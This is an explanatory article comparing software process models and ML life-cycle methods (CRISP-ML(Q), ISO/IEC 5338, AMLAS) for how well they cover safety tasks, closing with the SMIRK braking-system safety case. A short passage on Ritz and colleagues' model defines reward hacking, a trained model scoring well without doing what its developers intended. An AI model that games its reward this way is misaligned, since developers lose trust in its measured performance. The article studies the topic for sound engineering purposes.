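# Software Process Models in Machine Learning Development and the Coverage of Safety Tasks

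## What a software process model is

A software process model describes the tasks in a software project, their order, their inputs and outputs, and the conditions for moving from one to the next. Engineers were writing such models as early as the 1950s, when they built the first very large defence systems. A process model usually divides a system's life cycle, from first idea to retirement, into stages such as requirements, design, coding, testing and operation.

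Boehm (1988) wrote in *A Spiral Model of Software Development and Enhancement* that the purpose of a process model is to determine what a team should do next and how long it should keep doing it. A process model therefore has to specify both the order of the stages and the evidence that ends a stage, such as a signed requirements document or a test report with no serious failures. Engineers use the term "gate" for a point between stages where work may continue only if the stated evidence is present.

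The alternative is what Boehm calls code-and-fix, in which developers write some code and then repair it. After enough repairs, the code became so tangled that each further repair was expensive. Even well-designed programs often missed what users needed, and faults were expensive to remove because nobody had prepared for testing. The five models below are all meant to make teams think about some of these problems earlier. They differ mostly in what lets a team move to the next stage, when errors are found, and how much it costs to go back.

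### Waterfall

In the waterfall model, a team finishes each stage before it starts the next. Design starts when the specification document is approved, and coding starts when the design document is approved. Testing comes near the end, so the team tends to find mistakes in the requirements or the design late.

In *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970), Winston Royce, who worked mostly on spacecraft software, drew this scheme as a cascade from system requirements down to operations, but wrote that carrying it out this way "is risky and invites failure". He is nonetheless usually said to have invented and recommended it. His objection was that a team first experiences timing, storage and data transfer during testing, having only analysed them on paper until then. If the system fails at that point, a patch won't help. The team has to change the design or the requirements,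 which returns the project to its start, with an overrun of up to 100 per cent in schedule or cost.

Royce still called the sequential approach fundamentally sound, and he added five things to it: a preliminary program design before analysis, extensive documentation, a trial version, carefully planned testing (much of it by specialists who had not designed the program), and formal involvement of the customer before delivery. For a new kind of product, he wanted the customer to receive the second version, built after a pilot that might take 10 months of a 30-month project. People now remember him for a single pass through the sequence, although he warned against it.

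The scope of Royce's warning is debatable. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a book chapter that reads his paper closely, takes "risky" to mean only the version with no feedback between stages. But Royce also complained that design changes never stay between neighbouring stages, so feedback to only the previous stage would probably not have satisfied him either. Aalto University's course text *Software Process Models* notes that he never used the word "waterfall", and that the US Department of Defense still came to expect its contractors to use the model. According to Boehm, most government and industry standards for buying software were based on it by 1988. He had seen those standards push projects to write elaborate specifications of screens that nobody yet understood, and then large quantities of unusable code.

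### The V-model

The V-model keeps the waterfall's order but arranges the steps in a V. The team defines the system in increasing detail down the left side, builds it at the bottom, and tests it up the right side, starting with the smallest parts. Each level of definition on the left has a corresponding test at the same height on the right. The levels in this table come from *Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a guide to building road-traffic systems.

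| Level of definition | Matching test | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|
| Concept of operations | System validation | The system meets its users' needs |
| System requirements | System verification | The whole system meets its written requirements |
| High-level design | Subsystem verification | The larger parts work as designed |
| Detailed design | Unit or device testing | Each small part works as designed |

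On the descending side of the V-model, each step begins once the document from the previous step is approved. Teams also draft each test plan while they write the matching definition, which gives them a fair chance of spotting untestable requirements early.

The top two rows of the table distinguish verification from validation, and safety work depends on this distinction. Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, while validation checks that it does what is needed in real use, including whether the requirements were right. *High level SE Process Overview*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), makes the same distinction between testing against the requirements and validating against stakeholders' needs.

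Because of this pairing in the V-model, the earliest decisions are tested last. Unit testing catches coding errors early, when they are easy to fix, but a mistake about what users need can go unnoticed until the final tests, and correcting it may mean redoing all the work in between.

*Spiral Development* (Boehm, 2000) describes an error of this kind that a waterfall project caught partway through. In the early 1980s, the contractor TRW agreed to build an information system for more than a thousand users, under a contract that required a response time of under one second. After 2,000 pages of requirements, TRW's architects found that only a custom design with more than 25 minicomputers could meet this limit, at a cost of nearly $100 million. That system might have passed verification perfectly. But TRW and the customer then built a prototype, which showed that a four-second response would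 satisfy users 90 per cent of the time, and a $30 million design could deliver that.

### The spiral model

Boehm's answer was to let risk choose the next step. In the spiral model a project goes round the same cycle several times, and its total spending grows with every round:

1. The team states its objectives, the alternatives and the constraints.
2. It evaluates the alternatives and picks out the uncertainties that could sink the project.
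3. It resolves these as cheaply as it can, with a prototype, a simulation, a benchmark or a survey.
4. It develops the next level of the product, in whatever way the remaining risks call for.
5. It plans the next cycle and holds a review, where everyone concerned commits to the plan.

If the main remaining risk is that users will reject the interface, the team builds another prototype and writes only a brief specification. If the interface is settled and the main risk is in integrating components, the team writes ordinary waterfall specifications. In both cases, it deliberately skips some of the possible steps.

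Developers using the spiral model find errors in the risky parts early, often through a short study or a prototype that is then discarded. When TRW used the model to build an internal system of programming tools, the first round took two person-months and ruled out a class of designs that would have broken security rules. But the method depends on someone judging the risks correctly. TRW underestimated the chance that teams writing for non-Unix machines would refuse a Unix-based system, and fewer projects adopted it than Boehm and his colleagues had expected.

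"Risk" here also means risk to the project. Boehm defines it as anything that can cause a project to miss its goals, and measures exposure to it as the probability of a loss times the size of the loss. To decide how much testing is enough before release, he adds the exposure to loss from defects, which falls as testing goes on, to the exposure to loss from reaching the market late, which rises. The team should stop testing when the sum is smallest. He notes that an internet start-up reaches this point much sooner than the builder of a nuclear power plant. Both exposures measure lost profit, so harm to outsiders counts only if it costs the company money or if someone has made preventing it a goal of the project.

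The original spiral model had few fixed checkpoints. By 2000 Boehm had added three milestones. At one of them, stakeholders can hold up the project until it has eliminated its significant risks or has an acceptable plan for managing them.

### Agile methods and continuous delivery

Agile methods shorten the development cycle to weeks and end each cycle with a customer review. The Agile Manifesto, which Aalto University quotes, values working software over comprehensive documentation and responding to change over following a plan, while granting that documents and plans have some value. A typical iteration, or sprint, lasts two weeks or thirty days, according to the textbook chapter *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models* (2024). Each sprint ends on a set date, and the team replans after the review. The customer can catch visible errors within weeks, and fixing them takes part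 of the next sprint, but the process sets no time for finding errors that a customer would not notice in a demonstration.

*Software Process Models*, an overview article with the same title as the Aalto text, warns that in evolutionary development, an older relative of agile, continual modification degrades a program's structure until further changes become difficult and expensive. Engineers now treat much of this as technical debt, the extra work created later by taking a shortcut to deliver sooner.

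Continuous delivery replaces the sprint with the individual change as the unit of release. Each time a programmer submits a change, perhaps several times a day, a server builds the whole program and runs a fixed sequence of automated tests. If every test passes, the change is ready for release, and some teams release it with no further human decision. Errors that the tests cover show up within minutes or hours, while the programmer still remembers the change, so they are easy to fix. Other errors show up only when people use the program. Teams limit the damage by releasing to a small share of users first and keeping the previous version ready to restore. This works well for a problem like a broken checkout page, but badly for any harm that restoring the old version cannot undo.

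### What a late error costs

Much of the case for planning ahead rests on the belief that errors cost far more to fix late than early. Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* that a fix after delivery often costs 100 times as much as one during requirements and design. They added that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and that good architecture can lower it considerably even for large, critical ones.

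The evidence that issues take more effort to resolve in later phases is weaker than the claim's fame suggests. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation it found for the claim back to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related works. It identified nine sources with real project data, but often could not obtain the underlying numbers. It then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort.

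All 171 projects used one method, the Team Software Process, which the employer of two of the researchers had developed. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly improves how a project's work is logged and changes the work itself little. That is hard to reconcile with Boehm and Basili's report that the same method, together with its companion for individual programmers, can cut defects by a factor of ten or more in some organisations. Perhaps late errors are quick to fix in disciplined projects and slow to fix elsewhere. In any case, a universal multiplier of 100 deserves little trust. The finding is limited evidence about safety, because the study measured the time developers spent on a fix and not the harm the error did beforehand.

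### How machine-learning work proceeds

In machine learning, programmers write a procedure that finds rules in examples for turning an input into an answer, instead of writing those rules themselves. The result is a model, a large set of numbers fitted to data. A team first collects and cleans the data. During training, a program adjusts the numbers until the model's answers match the examples well. The team then evaluates the model on examples kept out of training and deploys it in a product. After deployment, the team monitors the model's performance because users and their data change.

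*Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models* describes how data scientists try many alternatives and discard most of them, although the process looks like a waterfall on paper. The chapter reproduces results from a 2008 experiment in which participants spent four hours building a model to recognise handwritten digits. Accuracy rose in uneven jumps separated by long flat stretches, and the final models differed substantially. Nobody can say in advance when, or whether, a model will reach a target, so a gate such as "95 per cent accuracy" is nearly impossible to schedule. Tackling the riskiest part first, as in the spiral model, does not help much either, because model development rarely splits into risky and less risky parts.

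Teams also differ in where they start. In about half of the projects observed for the chapter, the team began with a clear idea of the product and planned the model as one component. Many other teams begin with the model and design a system around it once it works. This avoids spending money on a product that turns out to be impossible, but some of these teams have had to abandon or rebuild the model because it was too slow or they had neglected important safety requirements. The chapter reports no accepted way to combine the two kinds of work, although proposals such as CRISP-ML(Q) exist.

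Large language models, which power chatbots and coding agents, go through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. It can then continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it useful and better behaved, and often begins with examples of good answers. Much post-training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates each attempt, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human raters, another model or a training environment, which is a simulated task with an automatic score. Every round changes the numbers that make up the model, so safety test results from before a round may no longer hold after it.

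### Safety tasks and task coverage

A safety task is development work that could allow harm if omitted. Examples are a hazard analysis (a search for system states that can lead to harm), a test, a review or a monitoring set-up. Such work seldom adds anything a customer would recognise as a feature. Royce saw this problem in 1970 with every step beyond analysis and coding, which customers would rather not pay for and developers would rather not do. He thought management's main job was to persuade both groups to accept these steps and then make the developers comply.

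Task coverage is the share of required safety tasks that the team did on the right version of the model and whose results it acted on. Suppose a project requires 20 safety tasks and the team ticks off 17. Three of the 17 were tests on a model that has since been trained further, and two others found problems that nobody followed up. Task coverage is therefore 12 out of 20, or 60 per cent, although the checklist shows 85 per cent.

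The three tasks that nobody did are the hardest to notice because they leave nothing to check, such as a wrong number from a wrong formula or the log of a badly run test. The program runs, the existing documents look as good as before, and the project may even be ahead of schedule. The gap shows only when someone compares the work with a list of what the team should have done.

Boehm describes a version of this in the spiral model. An inexperienced team may specify the easy, well-understood parts in great detail and say little about the dangerous, poorly understood ones, which gives "an illusion of progress" while the project heads for disaster. He thought that only an insightful review by experienced people would catch this. Waterfall offers some protection because it requires uniform detail, so even a novice reviewer can spot an empty chapter, but it also makes the few available experts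 spend time on noncritical detail. A spiral team skips steps deliberately and needs to record why, so that later readers can tell those steps from ones it overlooked.

Engineers seem to recognise the problem. Menzies and colleagues asked 17 practitioners whether missing requirements are the hardest to fix, and the median answer was 4, where 5 meant the strongest agreement, though this is a small sample of opinion. Boehm and Basili describe a related major source of avoidable rework, in which teams design for normal conditions, turn to abnormal ones late, and then have to break up the architecture to handle them.

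A list of required tasks can also have gaps. If nobody has thought of a hazard, the list will have no task that addresses it, and task coverage can reach 100 per cent without anyone examining the hazard.

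## Life-cycle models for machine learning

Staged development assumes that a team can write down what a system should do before building it, and that approved work mostly stays approved. Neither assumption holds well in machine learning. Several groups have therefore adapted the older process models, but people still disagree about how much of the staging to keep.

### What learning from data changes

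A programmer can trace a hand-written rule back to the requirement behind it. For a trained model, only the choice of data makes a requirement such as "recognise pedestrians" precise. The team often learns what the requirement should have been by examining the errors of a first version.

*Software Engineering for Machine Learning* (Amershi, Begel and colleagues, 2019) describes a nine-stage workflow that is common at Microsoft. A team sets the model's requirements; collects, cleans and labels data; chooses features, the pieces of information the model will use; and then trains, evaluates, deploys and monitors the model. The team can return to any earlier stage because of what it finds during evaluation or monitoring. For example, if engineers notice that real-world data differ a lot from the training data, they may have to collect more representative data and run the workflow again. Returning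 to the start is a normal part of machine learning work, although Royce feared it because of its effect on the budget.

Machine learning systems are also harder to maintain than conventional software. Engineers have good tools for tracking versions of code but weaker ones for data, whose format can change many times a day. A programmer can adapt somebody else's library by editing its code, but adapting a model to a new kind of input may require retraining it on new data, which can take as much work as building the original. Models that work together can also become entangled, so that changing one alters the behaviour of another.

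These problems also occur outside Microsoft. In *How does Machine Learning Change Software Development Practices?*, Wan, Xia and colleagues interviewed 14 people and surveyed 342 more in 26 countries. They found that machine learning development differs significantly from other software development in requirements, design, testing and process.

### From CRISP-DM to CRISP-ML(Q)

CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, dates from 2000 and became the usual model for projects that search a company's data for patterns. Its six phases roughly follow a waterfall, but a team can return to earlier ones. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2021) describes two gaps in the model. First, CRISP-DM has no phase for maintaining a machine-learning product, which may keep making decisions about new data for years, whereas a data-mining project ends when the analysts have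 their findings. Second, it gives no guidance on checking whether the team did each task well. The researchers, from Mercedes-Benz and the Technical University of Berlin, added quality assurance, the "Q" in the new name, to every phase.

| CRISP-DM | CRISP-ML(Q) | Microsoft's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding; data understanding | Business and data understanding | Model requirements; data collection |
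| Data preparation | Data preparation | Cleaning; labelling; feature engineering |
| Modelling | Modelling | Training |
| Evaluation | Evaluation | Evaluation |
| Deployment | Deployment | Deployment |
| No such phase | Monitoring and maintenance | Monitoring |

CRISP-ML(Q) merges the first two phases of CRISP-DM because the available data often change which business goals are feasible. In this merged phase, the team writes business, machine-learning and economic success criteria. Studer and colleagues give the example of a factory where manual inspection has a failure rate of 3 per cent. The business criterion is then a failure rate below 3 per cent, the machine-learning criterion is an accuracy above 97 per cent, and the economic criterion is the saving per part. The accuracy criterion does not fully capture the business criterion. If 2 per cent of the parts are faulty, a model that accepts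 every part is 98 per cent accurate but detects no faulty parts. Studer and colleagues add that data scientists might also optimise the true-positive rate, the share of faulty parts that the model detects, but a gate that tests only the minimum accuracy would still approve this model.

The team also checks feasibility in this phase. If there are too few examples, it should stop or pause the project. The team writes down what valid data look like (formats, plausible ranges, the maximum number of missing values allowed) and later applies the same rules to live data. The phase ends with a review of these documents.

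In data preparation, the team selects, cleans and reshapes the data. Each step can remove something important, so the team records which samples it discarded and why, and compares different ways of filling in missing values. An expert in the subject should also review the chosen features, because a model can test well by relying on irrelevant ones. Some image classifiers, for instance, recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photographs.

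During modelling, the team rates candidate models on at least six properties: performance on unseen data, robustness to bad inputs, ability to handle large volumes of data, explainability, complexity, and demand for computing resources. It begins with a simple model as a baseline. Because training involves chance, the team should repeat it with different random starting points and report the average and the spread. Reporting only the best run is a common practice that Studer and colleagues call dubious.

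In the evaluation phase of CRISP-ML(Q), the team tests the model on data held back for this purpose and never given to a partner. Ideally, a separate group collects this test set. The team breaks the results down by category and period to find weak spots, and also tests the model on noisy or false inputs. The phase ends with the clearest gate in the process, where experts in the subject and in machine learning compare the results with the criteria from the first phase and decide whether to deploy the model, return to an earlier phase or stop the project.

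At deployment, the hardware and the incoming data may differ from those in development. The team therefore evaluates the model again under increasingly realistic conditions and tests it with users. It releases the model gradually and prepares a fallback, such as the previous version, a system of fixed rules, or extra software that limits what the model can output.

Monitoring and maintenance is the phase that CRISP-DM lacks. A model's performance can fall because the world changes, sensors age, or somebody updates another part of the system. If an update changes the units of a signal and nobody tells the team, the model will process the new values as if they were in the old units. Automatic checks compare incoming data with the training data, and the team retrains the model when, for example, the number of anomalies reaches a set threshold. A retrained model has to pass evaluation again before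 it replaces the old one, so the team does not rely on outdated evaluation results. The decision to retrain is less strict, because the team weighs the cost of an update against the cost of the errors that an outdated model makes, and whether harm to outsiders counts as a cost is left open.

### One task through the loop

Within each phase of CRISP-ML(Q), the team takes its tasks through the same loop:

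1. It states the requirements and constraints.
2. It sets out the specific task and does it.
3. It names the risks.
4. If a risk is too high, it chooses a quality check, uses it to reduce the risk, and looks at the risk again.

As in the spiral model, "risk" here means risk to the project. Studer and colleagues state that they did not design the method for safety-critical systems. A real medical product would also need a method such as AMLAS for building a safety argument alongside the development stages. The medical example that follows is invented and only shows how the loop works.

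Suppose a team is building a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. One radiologist has labelled each of the team's 10,000 images as healthy or showing pneumonia. The requirement is that no more than 2 per cent of the labels are wrong. The constraint is that the hospital cannot pay for a panel of specialists to read every image. The main risk is that the model will learn to repeat the labelling mistakes.

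As a quality check, a panel relabels a random sample of 500 images and finds 20 wrong labels, or 4 per cent, which is twice the limit. The panel finds pneumonia in 50 of the images, and the radiologist had labelled 15 of those as healthy, an error rate of 30 per cent. The other five errors are among the 450 healthy images, a rate of about 1 per cent.

If the team also used these labels for evaluation, the results would be misleading. A model that copied the radiologist exactly would get a perfect score while missing 30 per cent of the pneumonia cases. The measured detection rate would be lower, at 87.5 per cent, for a model that identified every image correctly, because only 35 of the 40 images labelled as pneumonia in the sample show it.

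The requirement was also poor, because a 2 per cent limit allows ten errors in the sample, and if all ten were missed pneumonias, the labels would be wrong for a fifth of the sick patients. The team therefore adds a second requirement, that no more than 5 per cent of the pneumonia images carry a healthy label. Another radiologist rereads the roughly 9,200 images labelled healthy. The panel then checks a fresh sample of 2,000 images, because a sample with only 50 pneumonia cases is too small to test the new limit. It finds 16 wrong labels (0.8 per cent), including 3 among the 200 pneumonia images (1.5 per cent). The team records the result and moves on. If it later adds images from another clinic, it must repeat the check, because the result does not cover them.

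The loop worked here because someone identified label errors as a risk and thought to split them by type. But the loop has no step for checking whether the list of risks is complete.

### How Microsoft's teams described their work

CRISP-ML(Q) gives advice, while Microsoft's workflow is closer to a description of existing practice. Amershi and colleagues interviewed 14 people, mostly in senior roles, starting with leaders of experienced teams, who recommended others to interview. They then sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists on AI and machine learning, and 551 replied, about 13 per cent. Of the respondents, 42 per cent worked in data and applied science and 32 per cent in software engineering.

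Microsoft Research's questionnaire *Software Engineering and AI* (2019) defines AI broadly enough to include statistical modelling and counts project managers as people who work with it. The replies therefore cover a wide range of ordinary products, but they all come from one company and predate today's large language models.

Finding and managing data was the challenge respondents mentioned most often at every level of experience. Education and training ranked first among the least experienced third of respondents but ninth among the most experienced. The evaluation, deployment and later revision of models rose from fifteenth to fourth with experience. Amershi and colleagues think this is because experienced people get the harder tasks. It could also mean that newcomers underestimate evaluation, which would matter for safety work, but the survey cannot separate the two explanations.

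Some teams had practices that would help with task coverage. One respondent described tagging each model with its version and a record of its training data, so that anyone can tell which model a test result belongs to. Other teams inspected model errors by hand. But Studer and colleagues point out that the workflow itself has no quality checks for its stages. Amershi and colleagues also left compliance with Microsoft's principles on fairness and accountability outside the scope of their study.

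### Recording what depends on what

Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *Capturing Dependencies within Machine Learning via a Formal Process Model*, found that CRISP-ML(Q) did not make clear which tasks depend on which products. Their own model consists of activities, such as training, and artefacts, which can be datasets, models, or statements such as a specification or a test result. For each element e, the team records a set pre(e), containing everything that e needs, and a set post(e), containing everything that needs e. At any moment an element is inactive, active or done. Two rules govern the changes:

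- An element can be active only if everything in pre(e) is active or done.
- The team may reopen an element that was active or done, but then nothing in post(e) may remain done.

The second rule applies to each reopened element in turn, so one change reopens every later element that depends on it. Suppose a dataset leads to a trained model, the model to a test result, and the test result to what Ritz and colleagues call a factory quality seal, which records that the model passed validation in development. If somebody adds 500 images to the dataset, the model, the test result and the seal no longer count as done, because the evidence for them is out of date.

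The life-cycle model also distinguishes three kinds of goal: the written specification, the training target derived from it, and the reward that the training program maximises. If the reward rises but performance on the target does not, the trained model may be reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what its developers wanted.

This depends on people recording the links. If nobody has noted that a test assumes patients of a certain age, a change in the patients will not reopen that test. The rules also treat a corrected typo in the data like a new dataset, and a busy team might be tempted to omit a link that keeps forcing it to repeat its validation. Ritz and colleagues tried the model on one of their earlier projects, which trained cooperating agents in a simulation and had not reached deployment. They acknowledge that the model naturally fit well because they had built it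 from experience with that project and similar ones.

### ISO/IEC 5338

ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) is an international standard for the whole life cycle of an AI system. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024), has the same text. The standard builds on two older ones, for systems and for software, and sorts its processes into three groups: those that teams can use unchanged from the older standards, those they have to modify, and a few new ones, such as data engineering and continuous validation.

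Continuous validation means continuing to test a model after deployment, even if it is no longer being trained. This is necessary because the incoming data can become different from the training data (data drift), and the correct output for a given input can change (concept drift). In fraud detection, data drift occurs when customers start to shop differently, and concept drift occurs when criminals begin to imitate purchases that used to be harmless.

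The standard does not prescribe a particular life cycle. Its stages show which activities must come before others, but the stages can overlap, and a team can return to design after a failed verification. Different organisations may own different stages, such as when one company supplies the data and another trains the model. Project plans should leave some flexibility for creating the model because its progress is hard to predict.

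The standard's short conformance clause may be its most useful part for task coverage. A team that claims to follow the standard must carry out every process, activity and task in it, or document and justify leaving out any that is not relevant. Reviewers can then question the recorded reason for skipping a task, though that reason may still be a bad one. The clause covers only the general tasks listed in the standard, so it does not help with a hazard specific to one product. For safety-critical systems, the standard refers readers to other documents, and the AI risk guidance it relies on is not meant for managing product safety.

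### The dispute over stages

One argument against dividing machine-learning projects into stages is that nobody can predict how long the experiments will take. Agile software teams iterate partly because their customers are unsure what they want. In many machine-learning projects, according to *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models*, the goal is clear and stays the same, and the team iterates to learn whether any model can reach it. The work is also hard to divide among people working in parallel, and according to the chapter, documenting exploratory code up front has little value.

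Kelts and Sharma (2023), in *Reconciling Agile Development With AI Safety*, are worried about what happens to safety checks when development has no fixed sequence. They do not want waterfall back, because it finds problems late. They also think that agile's short cycles, mixed teams and regular feedback suit responsible development. But the checks in government guidance, such as the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, conflict with agile practice in several places:

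- An impact assessment needs a known final use, and in agile work the use keeps changing.
- Checks on the data need a pause before training, and agile methods exist to avoid pauses.
- An audit needs written records of decisions, and agile teams write few.
- Red-teaming, a deliberate attack on a system to find its weaknesses, may show that the design is wrong, but a sprint encourages a quick fix.

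If a model's use is never final, there is never a set time for an impact assessment. Kelts and Sharma add that responsibility is spread over overlapping teams, so no single developer has to notice a missing check. Where pay and promotion depend on narrow targets, people may also tune a model to pass its automatic tests. Kelts and Sharma want each team to include trained safety specialists and a named "ethics owner", and they want companies to be required to share safety information with each other and with government. They accept that this means more documentation and some deliberate delay.

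The article presents no data to support its argument, and it overstates the conflict in places. Under continuous delivery, for instance, teams don't need a defined stage to know when to run automatic tests. The argument is much stronger for checks that require human judgement, take a long time, or depend on a settled description of how the system will be used.

Practitioners seem less divided than this suggests. *Integrating Machine Learning with Software Development Lifecycles* (Laato, Mäntymäki and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 19 experts, each with at least five years in the industry. The interviewers asked how well each of four models describes machine-learning work: waterfall, spiral, scrum (an agile method) and DevOps, which joins development and operation through automated testing and release.

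The experts saw some use for all four models. A couple preferred waterfall, which surprised the researchers. One of them chose it because it is the easiest to read, although he would rather know the necessary steps than follow any model strictly. Another expert thought the spiral described model development well. MLOps, the version of DevOps for machine learning, seemed the most promising to the group as a whole because it includes monitoring in operation and gives managers and developers a shared view. One expert wanted to build governance checks into the pipeline to automate part of an auditor's work.

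The experts said that teams adapt whatever model they use. At one company, two data scientists work fairly independently during each sprint but always try to integrate their results with the rest of the product by the end of the sprint. The sample was small, with 19 experts found through personal recommendations, five of whom were professors. Their answers show what experienced people find workable but give little evidence of which approach misses fewer safety tasks.

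Tying each gate to an event instead of a date resolves much of the dispute. Experiments may take two weeks or six months, but the label check is due when the team freezes the dataset, and the final evaluation is due when somebody proposes a model for deployment. In the rules of Ritz and colleagues, an activity likewise starts when its inputs exist, and the stages in ISO/IEC 5338 set an order but no timetable. Frontier developers also have gates before events such as a release.

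A check triggered by an event works only if the team can recognise the event. A pilot that gains a few users every week has no obvious moment of deployment, so the team must decide beforehand how many users, or which kind of use, will trigger the check. How much to settle in advance also depends on the stakes. *Data Science and Software Engineering Process Models* recommends a process close to waterfall for a tool that helps judges estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, because rules on fairness and explanation limit which data and models the team can use. A start-up that transcribes audio can reasonably build its model first.

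### Evidence that the models help

The Microsoft survey provides the best available numbers, but they are weak evidence. Amershi and colleagues asked respondents about the two workflow stages on which they spent the most time. For each stage, respondents rated how far their team had defined goals, worked consistently, documented its practices, automated them, measured its effectiveness and kept improving. The average of these six ratings was the maturity score. Respondents also rated how effective their team's practices were. The correlation between maturity scores and effectiveness ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.76 depending on the stage, where 1 means that the rankings agree perfectly.

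Teams with a more mature process therefore rated themselves as more effective. But the same person gave both ratings in the same questionnaire, and anyone who thinks highly of their team will tend to rate both highly. The study had no outside measure such as faults or incidents. The researchers used the correlation to check that the maturity score made sense, and called it a first attempt. Even a real link between maturity and effectiveness would not show that mature teams miss fewer safety tasks.

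Studer and colleagues base CRISP-ML(Q) on practical experience and the literature, and report no trial of it. They cite surveys in which 75 to 85 per cent of machine-learning projects fell short of their sponsors' expectations, and attribute this partly to a lack of suitable process models. Such surveys cannot show that a better process would have rescued the projects. They also justify early checks on the grounds that late fixes are expensive, a claim for which Menzies and colleagues found little support. Ritz and colleagues acknowledge that they assume checking the process leads to better software. None of these groups compared similar teams with and without a process model and counted the errors that reached users.

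## Safety arguments built stage by stage

A team can finish every task in a process model and still be unable to explain why its product is safe. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation therefore use safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries mostly relied on design rules at the time. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to question those rules, because a developer could follow them all without examining the safety of the whole system.

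### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement about safety that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds pedestrians early enough for the car to stop". Evidence is a record of something the team measured or checked. The argument is the team's explanation of why the evidence supports the claim. If a detector found 93 per cent of the pedestrians in a test, the team still has to argue that the test images resemble the roads where the car will drive, that 93 per cent is enough, and that the detector found the pedestrians from far enough away.

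Engineers split a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the reasoning that connects them. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support.

The tree can help with checking task coverage. If nobody did a test, the claim that needed it has no evidence under it, and a reviewer can follow the branches upwards to see which other conclusions fail as a result. A checklist would show that the test is missing but not which conclusions depend on it.

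### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, attaches part of a safety case to each stage of developing a machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a template argument for each stage, which the development team fills in with its own evidence. The table omits the templates and the completed arguments.

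| Stage | What goes in | What must come out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the component | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of validating them | The model's requirements capture what the component's requirements intend |
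| 3. Data management | The model's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; three datasets; a log; validation results | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model's requirements; development and internal test data | A model; a development log; internal test results | The team developed the model adequately |
| 5. Verification | The model; its requirements; verification data | Verification results and a log | The model meets each requirement |
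| 6. Deployment | The model; system requirements and descriptions; operating scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | The safety requirements still hold once the component is in the system |

The team works through these stages alongside development and, as in CRISP-ML(Q), can return to earlier ones.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its argument starts from safety requirements that other engineers derived for the whole system and explicitly assumes that they did so correctly, so any hazard they overlooked may also be missing from the argument. AMLAS reduces this risk a little by requiring the team to analyse how the model's outputs can fail and to report any new failure to the people responsible for the whole system.

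The method is also meant mainly for models that learn once from labelled examples. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) state in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that they are primarily concerned with traditional components such as image classifiers, not with large language models.

### A pedestrian detector, from hazard to test

The fullest public example is SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for a simulated car. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it and published its complete safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They kept the driving conditions simple: a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright.

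**Scoping.** SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. If a collision is less than four seconds away, a model classifies the camera image to determine whether the object is a pedestrian. SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A workshop identified two hazards. The model may miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also mistake another object for a pedestrian, causing SMIRK to brake for no reason. This "ghost braking" can also kill people, and the driver can do almost nothing about it.

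**Safety requirements.** The team then derived numerical requirements from the hazards. The model must identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93 per cent, and within 50 metres it may miss no more than 7 per cent. False detections may not exceed 0.1 per cent per image. This limit is much stricter, which makes sense if drivers cannot correct ghost braking. The 80-metre range also fits the radar's four-second limit, because a car at 70 km/h travels about 78 metres in that time.

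The 93 per cent figure is harder to defend. Borg and colleagues took it from the AMLAS guidance, where it only illustrates what a performance requirement might look like. They then checked it in a feasibility analysis and system tests, which may show that it is workable for SMIRK, but nobody derived it from a tolerable number of deaths or injuries.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate a better method with a stop-sign detector. The team first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are tolerable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It divides this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. It can then use the camera's frame rate and the car's rule for combining frames to work out how many frames need a correct detection. Paterson and colleagues arrive at 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, but they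 do not give the figures they used.

The percentage of images with misses also doesn't show which pedestrians the model misses. If it misses pedestrians in 7 per cent of images, it might miss each pedestrian occasionally, or it might miss one pedestrian in 14 every time. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99 per cent of five-image sequences, the model miss a pedestrian at most once.

The team also held a formal inspection, with reviewers reading the requirements separately and then comparing their findings. As a result, the team added one requirement that the model identify pedestrians regardless of their size and another that it identify them regardless of their appearance. Without these additions, a detector that worked poorly for children could have met every written requirement.

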